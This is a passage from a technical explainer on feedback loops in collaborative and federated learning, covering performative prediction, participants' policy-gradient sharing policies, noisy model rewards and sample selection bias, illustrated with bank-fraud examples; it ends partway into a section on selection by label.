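# When participants choose what to share: feedback loops between a shared model and its training data

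## What does it mean for training data to depend on the model?

Supervised learning fits a model to examples with known answers so that it can predict the answers for new ones. Each example $z$ pairs features $x$ with an outcome $y$. In intensive care, $x$ might be a patient's hourly measurements and $y$ whether that patient later went into septic shock, a dangerous collapse of blood pressure during an infection. The model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written $\theta$. A loss function $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures how badly the model does on one example, and training searches for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss.

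Nobody cares much about the loss on old examples, of course. What matters is the loss on future ones, and the standard theory connects the two by assuming that both come from one fixed probability distribution $Q$. The expected loss under that distribution is the model's risk:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

With enough examples from $Q$, the average loss in the training data comes close to this number. The guarantee covers $Q$ and nothing else.

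Hospital data illustrate how much that restriction can worsen a model's predictions. In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that had done well on records from a Boston hospital on patients in Amsterdam. They also trained it on Amsterdam records and tested it on Boston patients. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On Amsterdam patients, the network reached 0.89 after training on Amsterdam records and 0.77 after training on Boston records. On Boston patients, it reached 0.83 after training on Boston records, according to the network's original study, and 0.60 after training on Amsterdam records. Some of the causes are mundane, such as missing data. Blood urea nitrogen, a routine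 kidney measurement, was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data.

Differences of this kind seem to be normal between hospitals. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared one Swiss and two American intensive-care datasets on 48 measurements that vary over a patient's stay. With more than 200,000 stays, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so effect sizes are more informative. The Swiss dataset differed from each American one by a medium or large amount on 16 to 18 measurements, while the two American datasets differed that much on seven.

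One remedy is to train on everyone's data at once. Tan and colleagues' combined model scored 0.75 in Boston and 0.84 in Amsterdam, which was better than the other city's model in both places but no better than the local model in either. However, the confidence intervals for the combined and local models overlap in Amsterdam, and the Boston comparison relies on the older study.

### Two ways to train together

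In collaborative learning, several parties contribute data to one model. For example, a group of banks might want a shared fraud detector. Fraud is rare, each bank sees only some types of it, and those types change quickly, so each bank could benefit from the others' cases. Each bank is a *participant*, which holds data and may contribute some of it. The *learner* is whoever trains the shared model, perhaps a service provider that the banks have hired.

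In the first form of collaboration, the banks send records to the learner, which trains on the combined set. In the second, federated learning, the records stay with the banks. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a typical round into steps. The server picks some participants and sends them the current model and a training program. Each participant runs the program on its own data to produce an update, which is a proposed change to the parameters. The server aggregates the updates, changes the shared model accordingly and starts again. There are typically between 2 and 100 participants when they are organisations, and there can be billions when they are phones. The attraction of federated learning is privacy, which is the reason the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection authority, gives in its *TechDispatch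 #1/2025* (2025).

The two forms are similar for the purposes of this report, because a bank in a federated scheme still chooses which records its local program runs on. A server that never sees raw records will also have a harder time noticing that some are missing. *Pooled data* can therefore mean whatever the learner receives in a round, either the records themselves or only updates computed from them.

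Sharing data is usually voluntary. In July 2026 two American bank regulators encouraged banks to follow new guidance that widens the legal protection for sharing information about fraud, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud*. The guidance covers exchanging information, not training a shared model, but each bank faces the same decision about what to share. Vijayan and Low (2024), in *Self-Interested Agents in Collaborative Machine Learning*, list reasons to withhold some data. A bank or hospital may want to keep a competitive edge, may doubt the quality or relevance of what others contribute, or may find that the combined model does little for its own purposes. A participant's rule for choosing what to contribute is its *sharing policy*. The rule can be random. For instance, a bank might send online-shopping fraud three times out of four and a sample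 of all its data otherwise.

The pooled data can differ from the *global distribution*, written $G$ here, which is the distribution of cases the model is meant to serve, whether or not anyone shares them. A model's *full-population risk* is $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, G)$. Vijayan and Low make this the learner's objective, but point out that the data the learner receives depends on each participant's local data and sharing policy, and that the policy responds to the models the participant has received. In the extreme, a whole kind of case drops out of the pooled data's *support*, the set of cases that have some chance of appearing in it.

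### Shifts from outside and shifts the model causes

Data change for many reasons unrelated to any model, such as a hospital buying a new analyser, its patients getting older, or a new payment app enabling new kinds of fraud. A rough test of whether the model contributed to a shift is to imagine that the learner had deployed a different model and everything else had stayed the same. If the next batch of data would have looked different, the model caused at least part of the shift; otherwise, the shift came from outside. The test is hard to apply to a real system because nobody observes the batch that the other model would have produced.

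Most research on shifts that a model causes deals with people who change what they do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of bank customers who alter their payment patterns to look like better credit risks. Such shifts can also happen without anyone trying to fool the model. When a navigation service recommends the fastest road out of a concert, so many drivers may take it that it becomes slow. A borrower whom a model rates as risky may get a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In all these cases, deploying the model changes the world itself.

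Selective sharing leaves the world as it was. Suppose the banks' common model does well on card fraud and badly on forged invoices, and one bank concludes that its invoice cases are buying it nothing, so it stops sending them. Criminals go on forging invoices at the same rate as before. Only the next training set has changed. In one respect this makes life easier than behaviour change does, since the global distribution stays put and still gives the learner something definite to aim at. In another respect it is nastier: from the pooled data alone, the learner cannot tell a fall in invoice fraud from a fall in the sharing of invoice fraud. (A real system may well have both kinds of shift at once. A fraud detector also changes what fraudsters try.)

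*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the loops found in 24 papers, mostly on algorithmic fairness, into five types according to which part of the system a decision feeds back into. Two of the types concern who or what enters the training data. In one, non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and the company then retrains it on the native speakers who remain. In the other, a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. In all the strategic cases the review listed, people changed themselves or their observable features. It listed no paper in which people acted strategically in either of the two types about training data, which is where banks that weigh up what to share would fit.

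A related problem is strategic withholding by the people a model judges. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies college applicants who take two admission tests and report only the better score. As in selective sharing, which data go missing depends on the classifier. But the applicants hide features from the model when it judges them, to improve their chances of admission, and the college can still train on honest historical records. A bank that withholds its invoice cases removes whole examples from the training set, and no decision about the bank depends on whether it shares them.

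### Distribution maps, stable models and optimal ones

Economists worried about predictions that change their own targets long before machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was forecasting and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be correct under some conditions. Suppose that publishing a forecast $\hat{y}$ between 0 and 1 leads to the outcome $R(\hat{y})$, also between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal of the unit square, and at that point $\hat{y} = R(\hat{y})$, so the forecast comes true after publication. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025)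 proves that accurate predictions are always efficiently attainable, however predictions influence the data, but also shows that they are often undesirable.

Machine learning got its own version from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the colleagues being Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, who later wrote the survey. Their main device is the *distribution map*, which takes a deployed model to the distribution of data seen after its deployment:

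$$\theta \mapsto \mathcal{D}(\theta)$$

The definition doesn't specify how the model affects the data, so it can describe customers who change their habits or banks that withhold records. It does assume that the same model always produces the same data distribution, regardless of what came before, which is a strong assumption when participants are still working out what to share. The map's *sensitivity* is the most the distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. Formally, it is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which $\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon \lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$ holds for every pair of models, where $\mathcal{W}$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A sensitivity of zero means the distribution is the same for every model, as in the standard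 learning problem.

The usual response to changing data is to fit again. *Repeated retraining* means fitting a new model to the data that the last one induced, deploying it, and carrying on:

$$\theta_{t+1} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_t))$$

If the sequence settles, which depends among other things on the sensitivity, it settles on a *stable model*, one that is the best fit to the data it induces:

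$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_S))$$

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model induces never give a reason to change it. Some problems have no stable model. For those, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses a *stable mixture*, which chooses at random among several models. No single model performs better than the mixture on the data the mixture induces.

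A *performatively optimal model* has the lowest loss on its own induced data when every rival faces the data that the rival would induce:

$$\theta_O \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

The two formulas differ only in the second argument. For stability, the data stay fixed while the candidate models vary, so a learner can check it by collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether another model does better on those data. For optimality, the data change with each candidate. Checking it requires knowing what data would be collected under every other model, which Kehrenberg and colleagues note is usually much harder.

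Selective sharing adds a third target, the best model for the global distribution:

$$\theta_G \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, G)$$

A low loss on $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is worth having when people change their behaviour, because $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is then the population that the model ends up serving, but when participants choose what to share, it is only the data the learner sees. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a learner can lower its loss either by fitting the current data better or by steering the data towards something easier to predict. With selective sharing, steering can mean driving difficult cases out of the shared data.

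A toy example with one parameter shows how far apart the three targets can be. Suppose that half of the transactions that banks flag as suspicious are fraud. The model is a single number $\theta$, its estimate of that proportion, and the loss is $(z - \theta)^2$, with $z = 1$ for fraud and $z = 0$ for an honest transaction. The banks share every honest transaction, but they share fewer fraud cases when the model's estimate is lower, because a model that underestimates fraud is of little use to them. Assume that fraud makes up a fraction $0.1 + 0.5\theta$ of the pooled data, with $\theta$ between 0 and 0.8.

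A learner that starts at the correct value, 0.5, receives data with 35% fraud and refits to 0.35. The next batch has 27.5% fraud, and the one after that about 24%. The sequence converges to 0.2, where the banks share a quarter of their fraud cases and the model exactly matches the fraud rate in the data it receives. But the loss on induced data is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where the banks share one fraud case in nine and a model that predicts no fraud is correct on 90% of the data it receives.

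| Target | $\theta$ | Loss on the pooled data it induces | Full-population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the global distribution | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stable model | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Performatively optimal model | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The learner can measure the loss on pooled data for any model it deploys, and the model that ignores fraud has the lowest loss by a clear margin. That model also has the highest full-population risk, but measuring this risk requires cases that the banks have not shared.

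## How does a participant learn what to share from the model it receives?

The toy example assumed that banks share fewer fraud cases when the estimate of fraud is lower. In Vijayan and Low's framework from December 2024, each participant instead learns its sharing policy by trial and error. A bank shares some data, scores the model it gets back, and uses the score to adjust the chance of sharing the same kind of data again. It doesn't need to know how the learner trains the model or what the other banks hold. The score is a single number, and it is the only information about the model that affects the bank's policy.

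### One round

Each round starts with a fresh batch of data. The bank ranks the batch by value and splits it into partitions, for instance the top, middle and bottom thirds. Its policy consists of one adjustable number $\nu_s$ for each partition $s$, and a formula called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi_\nu(s) = \frac{e^{\nu_s}}{\sum_j e^{\nu_j}}$$

Raising one of the numbers makes its partition more likely and the others less likely. No probability ever reaches exactly zero.

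The bank draws one partition at random with these probabilities and sends it to the learner. It divides the rest of the batch into a larger part for training and a smaller part for testing. When the learner returns a model, the bank fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further, on the unshared training part. Then it scores the result on the test part. Write $m_s$ for the score after sharing partition $s$. The bank's objective is the average score under its policy:

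$$F(\nu) = \sum_s \pi_\nu(s)\, \mathbb{E}[m_s]$$

To improve $F$, the bank needs its gradient, the direction in which $F$ rises fastest. The obvious difficulty is that the bank shares only one partition per round, so it never finds out what the other two would have earned. Policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, gets around this with the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient of $F$ into an average over the bank's own draws:

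$$\nabla F(\nu) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,m_s\, \nabla \log \pi_\nu(s)\,]$$

The score from one draw, multiplied by $\nabla \log \pi_\nu(s)$, is therefore correct on average. For the softmax, $\nabla \log \pi_\nu(s)$ is just $\mathbf{1}_s - \pi_\nu$, where $\mathbf{1}_s$ has a 1 in position $s$ and zeros elsewhere. With a step size $b$, the update after round $t$ is

$$\nu_{t+1} = \nu_t - b\, m_t\, (\mathbf{1}_{s_t} - \pi_{\nu_t})$$

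The minus sign needs some care. Vijayan and Low describe participants as maximising the performance of the model they receive, yet this update makes the average score smaller. If a high score meant a good model, the bank would be teaching itself to get bad ones. The sensible reading is that $m$ is a loss, so that lower is better. The convergence proof fits this reading, because it measures progress towards the minimum of $F$. So do the evaluation functions that Vijayan and Low suggest for the learner, such as mean squared error, which fall as predictions improve. (Someone who prefers a score where higher is better can change the minus to a plus.)

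### One update in numbers

Suppose all three partitions start with $\nu = 0$, so each has a probability of one third. The bank draws the middle third, gets a loss of 0.6 and uses a step size of 0.5. The value of $\nu$ for the middle third changes by $-0.5 \times 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = -0.2$, and each of the other two changes by $0.5 \times 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = +0.1$.

| Partition | Old probability | New $\nu$ | New probability |
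|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 33.3% | 0.1 | 36.5% |
| Middle third (shared) | 33.3% | −0.2 | 27.0% |
| Bottom third | 33.3% | 0.1 | 36.5% |

The bank is now less likely to share the middle third, even though 0.6 may be a good result. Suppose the average losses are 0.9 for sharing the top third, 0.6 for the middle and 0.75 for the bottom. The bank has then become less likely to choose its best option. As long as losses are positive, each draw makes the bank less likely to choose the partition it just drew. The method still works on average because worse partitions have higher losses, which lower their numbers more. Over the three possible draws, the middle third's number is expected to rise by 0.025, but a single draw of the middle third lowers it by 0.2, eight times as much.

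The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, a reference value such as the average loss, from each score. With a baseline of 0.75, the same draw would have raised the middle third's probability to 35.0%, and the expected update would be unchanged. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that baselines affect more than the noise in the updates. Depending on the baseline, a learning agent may keep repeating whatever it has just tried ("committal" behaviour) or keep moving away from it. Vijayan and Low's update has no baseline, so with positive losses the bank becomes less likely to repeat whatever it has just drawn. If it scored models by accuracy and flipped the sign, it would instead reinforce whatever it drew first.

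The bank tests the model on part of what it did not share, so the choice of partition changes the test as well as the model. Suppose the learner ignores everything it receives and returns the same model every round, with a loss of 0.9 on the bank's top third and 0.3 on the rest. Without fine-tuning, the bank records a loss of 0.3 when it shares the top third, because it then tests the model only on easy cases. When it shares either of the other thirds, the test includes the hard cases and the recorded loss is 0.6. The policy will drift towards sharing the top third even though sharing makes no difference to the model. This might happen to help the learner, which would receive the cases its model handles worst, but the bank would have learned nothing about what it gains from sharing. It could avoid the problem by setting aside a test sample from the whole batch before it draws a partition.

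### Why every participant gets a different model

If every bank received the same model, a bank could share worthless data and live off the others' contributions. Vijayan and Low's answer is to give better contributors better models. The learner trains one model $\theta$ and sends participant $i$ a blurred copy,

$$\theta^i = \theta + \eta^i, \qquad \lVert \eta^i \rVert \le 1 - g(w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the participant's weight in training, a share of a total of 1 that the learner sets according to how well its model does on the data each participant sent. The learner picks the noise $\eta^i$ uniformly at random from all vectors up to the maximum length. Because the noise averages to zero, it doesn't push the model in any particular direction. But near a model with the lowest possible loss, a move in any direction tends to make the loss worse, so more noise usually means a worse model.

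The function $g$ is the distortion function, which controls how steeply the reward rises with weight. It never decreases, and it satisfies $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$. The simplest choice is $g(w) = w$, which adds no extra incentive. One of the alternatives that Vijayan and Low list is the quadratic $g(w) = (1+\lambda)w - \lambda w^2$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For three banks with unequal weights, the maximum noise would be:

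| Weight | With $g(w) = w$ | With the quadratic, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The quadratic reduces everyone's noise, but it halves the leading bank's noise and cuts the last bank's by only a fifth.

The scheme takes little compute, since the learner trains only once however many participants there are, but its incentives look weaker. The weights add up to 1, so they measure a bank's standing relative to the others. Ten equally good contributors would each have a weight of 0.1 and, with $g(w) = w$, a maximum noise of 0.9. A bank gets a clean copy only if all the other banks have a weight of 0. A bank can also raise its weight by sending cases that the model already gets right, whereas the test described earlier encourages banks to send hard cases.

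The noise also isn't scaled to the model, since its length is at most 1 whether the parameters are tiny or huge. Spread over a million parameters, noise of length 1 changes each by about 0.001, which may be harmless, though noise of the same length could wreck a small model. Vijayan and Low drew the noise from a ball rather than a sphere so that its length would vary, but it barely varies in high dimensions because almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. With 1,000 parameters, more than 99.99% of draws have at least 99% of the maximum length.

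The worst consequence for the bank's policy may be that the noise hides the effect of the bank's own sharing. Vijayan and Low's guarantee for the learner uses step sizes that shrink as the planned number of rounds grows. For 10,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.004. If the learner takes ten steps per round and gradients have length at most 1, everyone's data together can move the model by at most 0.04 in a round, while three equally weighted banks would receive noise of length up to 0.67. A bank's sharing also affects its future weight, and therefore its future noise, but the policy update doesn't capture this effect because it credits each draw only with the score from the same round.

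Earlier designs set the amount of noise more closely by its effect on the model. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang, Low and colleagues (2020) start from each party's Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. They then add noise to the combined training data and tune the amount so that each party's model is worth what the party has earned. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) also solves for the amount of noise that gives each party its target reward, and notes that different random draws of the noise lead to different rewards. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) reconsiders what the target should be, and argues that raising a weak model's accuracy from 10% to 20% may deserve more credit than raising a strong one's from 90% to 92%.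 Vijayan and Low skip the valuation step, so their scheme doesn't check how much worse a given amount of noise makes a particular model.

Participants could also remove much of the noise. *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace* (2018) proposes selling noisier models at lower prices, and warns that a buyer might combine several cheap, inaccurate copies into an accurate one. Vijayan and Low's learner draws fresh noise every round, so a bank can cut the noise to about a fifth by averaging its last 25 copies once the underlying model has nearly stopped changing. Two banks could also swap models and average them.

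### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The main text of the December 2024 version offers proofs and no experiments, so the case for the participant's algorithm rests on its theorem. Take $T$ rounds with a step size of $1/\sqrt{T}$, and let $R$ be one of those rounds picked at random. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla F(\nu_R) \rVert^2 \le \frac{F(\nu_0) - F^* + C}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $F^*$ is the lowest possible value of $F$, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the size of the scores and the shape of the policy. A point with a gradient of zero is called stationary. To bring the expected squared gradient below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the participant needs a number of rounds of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

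In the proof, each update lowers $F$ on average by an amount proportional to the squared gradient, apart from a small error due to the random draw. Since $F$ can't fall below $F^*$, the gradients can't stay large for long.

For a softmax policy and losses between 0 and 1, $C$ is at most 2.5 and the bound's numerator is at most 3.5, so reaching a tolerance of 0.01 takes up to 122,500 rounds. The squared gradient of such a policy can never exceed 0.125, so the bound is uninformative until $T$ passes 784, which is 15 years for a bank that gets a new model every week. These are worst-case constants, and a real policy may well learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't show this. Its guarantee also applies to a randomly chosen past round, while the bank acts on its latest policy.

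Stationarity is a weak goal in any case. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that any softmax policy that is nearly certain of its choice has a gradient close to zero, whether the choice is good or bad. Suppose a bank shares its top third 98% of the time and its middle and bottom thirds 1% of the time each. Its loss is 0.1 when it shares the middle third and 0.9 otherwise. The average loss is 0.89, almost the worst possible, but the squared gradient is about 0.0001, small enough to count as stationary by most standards.

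*Small steps no more* (2025) studies the same update, also without a baseline, for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards come from fixed distributions. It proves that the agent ends up choosing the best option almost always, at any constant step size, provided no two options have the same average reward. If $F$ were a fixed function, this result would rule out getting stuck forever on a bad partition, but it is asymptotic, so it gives no bound on how long learning takes.

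Vijayan and Low's proof also treats $F$ as fixed, which is a serious problem here. The loss after sharing the middle third depends on the returned model, which depends on everything the learner has trained on so far, the current weights and what the other banks share this round. All of these change as the loop runs, so each round $t$ has its own objective $F_t$, and an update that lowers $F_t$ may not lower $F_{t+1}$. The budget argument then fails because changes in the objective can keep adding to the budget.

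The proof can be repaired by counting those top-ups. Let $V_T$ be the total amount by which the objective changes from round to round, measured at the policies the bank actually uses. The same steps then give

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla F_R(\nu_R) \rVert^2 \le \frac{F_0(\nu_0) - F^* + C + V_T}{\sqrt{T}}$$

with $F^*$ now the lowest value over all rounds. If $V_T$ stays bounded, the original rate survives. If the objective keeps changing by even 0.001 per round, then after 10,000 rounds $V_T$ is 10 and the bound is 0.135, which is again worse than no theorem at all. The drift would stay small if the learner and the other banks settled down, but whether they do is exactly what one would like to know. And even the repaired version covers only how this round's sharing affects this round's model. It leaves out the effect on later ones.

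*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) studies convergence when agents each follow their own policy gradient while their joint policy changes the rewards and the environment. The paper limits how strongly the environment can respond to a change in policy and assumes a potential game, in which one common function tracks what any agent gains or loses by changing its policy alone. Even under these assumptions, its general bounds include an extra term for the environment's response. Vijayan and Low's participants may not meet these conditions. Banks that all wanted the same model for the same customers would come close to a potential game, but each participant chooses its own evaluation function. The weights also add up to 1, so less noise for one bank means more for another.

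### The policy carries its whole history

Adding up the updates shows what the policy depends on after $t$ rounds:

$$\nu_t = \nu_0 - b \sum_{k<t} m_k\, (\mathbf{1}_{s_k} - \pi_{\nu_k})$$

This sum includes the score $m_k$ of every model the bank has received. Two banks with identical data can therefore receive the same model today and still share different things tomorrow, because one of them received a model that scored badly a year ago. The distribution map defined earlier does not allow for this difference.

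*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to data that depend on the previous distribution as well as the current model. In its simplest example, the data are a single number $d$, and the learner always refits its model $\theta$ to the latest value. If the next value is $1 + 0.6\theta$, retraining converges to 2.5. If the response to the model stays the same but the next value also depends on the old one, as in $1 + 0.6d + 0.6\theta$, then starting from 1 the sequence runs 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grows without limit.

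In another of their examples, the influence of old models fades by a constant factor each round. In Vijayan and Low's policy, an early score keeps its full weight in the sum. The softmax makes this worse because it can lead a bank to share a partition only about once in 100 rounds. If the model has since improved to the point where sharing that partition would help the bank, the bank may take a very long time to notice.

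Farina and Perdomo give a guarantee for the learner that holds even when the data depend in any way on all previous models. Over a long run, the learner's sequence of models does about as well as the best single model would have done on the same data. The participants' policies can keep changing throughout.

A slowly changing model also doesn't ensure that sharing changes slowly. Suppose the learner returned the same model for many rounds, so that each partition had a fixed average loss. By the result in *Small steps no more*, the bank would end up sharing the partition with the lowest loss almost every time, even if that loss were only 0.001 below the next lowest. A slight change to the model could then give another partition the lowest loss, and after enough rounds the bank would share that one almost every time instead.

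## Why does the pooled data stop following the global distribution?

A sharing policy gives each of a bank's cases some chance of reaching the learner, and Bayes' rule turns those chances into the distribution of what arrives. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, use the rule to describe biased data from a single source. With $s = 1$ when the source shares a case,

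$$\Pr[z \mid s=1] = \frac{\Pr[s=1 \mid z]\,\Pr[z]}{\Pr[s=1]}$$

If two cases are equally common but the bank is twice as likely to share one of them, that one appears twice as often in the shared data. Dividing by $\Pr[s=1]$ only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

With several participants, the learner receives a sum of such terms. Suppose participant $i$ gathers $n_i$ cases per round from its local distribution $P_i$, and shares a case $z$ with probability $a_i(z;\theta)$ when the current model is $\theta$. The pooled distribution is then

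$$\mathcal{D}(\theta)(z) = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, P_i(z)\, a_i(z;\theta)}{\sum_j n_j\, \bar a_j(\theta)}$$

where $\bar a_j(\theta)$ is the fraction of its cases that participant $j$ shares on average. On the right-hand side, the model appears only in the sharing probabilities. This is the distribution map for a world in which the model changes what participants share and nothing else.

In Vijayan and Low's framework, $a_i(z;\theta)$ is the probability of drawing the partition that contains $z$. A bank that splits its batch into thirds always sends a third of its data, so its policy affects which cases arrive but not how many. The formula averages over the bank's draws, so the data in any single round are more uneven than this average. Because the policy depends on the scores of all earlier models, $a_i(z;\theta)$ is shorthand for how the bank shares once it has had time to adjust to $\theta$.

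### Different banks, unequal amounts and selection

Suppose two banks, North and South, each have 1,000 fraud cases a month. North has 800 cases of card fraud and 200 forged invoices, while South has 400 and 600. Their combined cases make up the global distribution, in which 40% are forged invoices.

| What the banks share | Card fraud | Forged invoices | Invoices as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
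| Everything | 1,200 | 800 | 40% |
| North everything, South a random quarter | 900 | 350 | 28% |
| Both banks all their card fraud and half their invoices | 1,200 | 400 | 25% |
| South starts from a random quarter, then both banks withhold half their invoices | 900 | 175 | 16% |

The large differences between the banks don't distort the pool as long as both share everything. They do when South contributes a smaller fraction of its data than North, because South has most of the invoices. If both banks had the same mix of fraud, invoices would still make up 40% of the pool even if South shared only a random quarter of its data. When banks select which of their own cases to share, they can distort the pool even if they are identical, for example if both withhold half their invoices.

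Differences between participants can be harmful by themselves when a participant's data misrepresent the cases it covers. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (2024) models this situation by giving each participant a local distribution at some distance from the target, perhaps because of low-quality sensors, and training the common model on all the pooled samples. If South's staff recorded many forged invoices as honest, sharing every record would pass on the mistake.

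Participants usually choose both how much data to share and which data. In *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (2023), they decide how many samples to collect and share as well as which ones. The amount can also depend on the model. In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2020), Creager, Madras and colleagues discuss a model by Hashimoto and colleagues in which each group of users keeps a fixed distribution of features and labels, but badly served groups shrink, as when the voice assistant loses its non-native speakers. Overall accuracy can then improve because the group with the most errors makes up a smaller share of users.

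Vijayan and Low's learner is less affected by differences in how much data participants share. It averages the loss within each participant's data and then multiplies by that participant's weight $w_i$, so $w_i$ replaces $n_i \bar a_i(\theta)$ as the participant's share of the training mix. A bank with a large weight can therefore strongly influence the model even if it sends few cases.

The same counts could also come from a change in the cases themselves. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, uses "source component shift" for a change in the proportions of the underlying sources, and "sample selection bias" for a process that rejects some cases. If South had shared everything but lost three quarters of its customers, the second row of the table would be the same, but 28% would be the correct figure.

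### When selection leaves the relation between features and labels intact

The damage from selection depends on what a bank uses to select transactions. Vijayan and Low imagine one bank whose highest-valued transactions are mostly fraudulent and another that prefers transactions from risky types of merchant, such as online electronics retailers. Merchant type is a feature, part of $x$, whereas fraud is the label $y$ that the model predicts.

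*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) sorts selection into four cases along these lines. The names in the last column come partly from machine learning and partly from the statistics of missing data.

| The chance of sharing depends on | Effect on the relation between $x$ and $y$ | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Neither features nor label | None | Missing completely at random |
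| Features only | None, where the chance is above zero | Covariate shift, or missing at random |
| Label only | Multiplies the odds of fraud by the same factor everywhere | Prior probability shift |
| Features and label together | Can be different for every $x$ | Missing not at random |

The missing-data terms go back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the missing data. For conclusions based on how an estimate would vary between samples, Rubin requires both that the missing data are missing at random and that the observed data are "observed at random".

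Selection on features is the mildest kind of bias. If a bank looks only at $x$ when deciding what to share, it is as likely to share a fraudulent transaction as a legitimate one with the same $x$, so the proportion of fraud at that $x$ is the same in the pool as in the bank's own data. Hardt (2026) proves a related result for squared loss in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. If the learner has unlimited data and can choose any prediction function, its fitted predictions stay the same however much the frequency of each $x$ changes, provided that no $x$ disappears.

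Real models are less flexible. A straight line fitted to a curved relation follows the curve most closely where the data are densest, so changing the density changes the line. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, shows that with a large sample, ordinary unweighted fitting is optimal if the form of the model is correct. If the form is wrong, it is better to weight each example by how common its features are in the population relative to the sample. Storkey argues that this benefit is computational, because weighting helps a simple model fit the region where people will use it, whereas a richer model could have fitted every region. That seems right in principle, but it doesn't help a learner that has to keep its model simple.

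Zadrozny tested selection by a feature, age, on a public dataset by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. The test set included people of all ages. For logistic regression, which models the chance of each label given the features, the disadvantage of the biased sample shrank as the sample grew. For naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, the error rate rose as the biased sample grew. A soft-margin support vector machine had roughly the same disadvantage at every sample size. Decision trees did well, although Zadrozny's analysis had suggested that they would be sensitive to the bias.

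The mild case also requires the learner to have every feature that the bank used to select transactions. Suppose that half of the transactions with a given $x$ come from electronics shops, where 30% are fraudulent, and half from elsewhere, where 10% are. The true fraud rate at that $x$ is 20%. If the bank shares only the electronics transactions and removes the merchant's type for confidentiality, the rate in the learner's data is 30%. The selection therefore distorts the relationship between $x$ and the label, even though the bank never looked at the label.

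Pooling creates a similar problem even when the learner has all of the banks' features. Suppose that transactions with the same $x$ are fraudulent 10% of the time at one bank and 30% at another, and that the two banks have equal numbers of them. The pooled rate is 20% when both share everything. If the first bank cuts its sharing of these transactions to a quarter, the pooled rate becomes

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.10 + 1 \times 0.30}{0.25 + 1} = 0.26$$

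Although each bank selected data using only the features, the relation between features and labels in the pool still changed. Including the bank's identity among the features would fix this, but the model would then learn partly separate relations for different banks.

### Selection on labels and on the model's errors

Zadrozny considers selection on features the most important case in practice, which is reasonable for many datasets. Doctors choose who gets a treatment before anyone knows the side effects, so they can't choose patients based on them. But a bank that shares training data already knows which transactions turned out to be fraud, so it can choose what to share based on that label.

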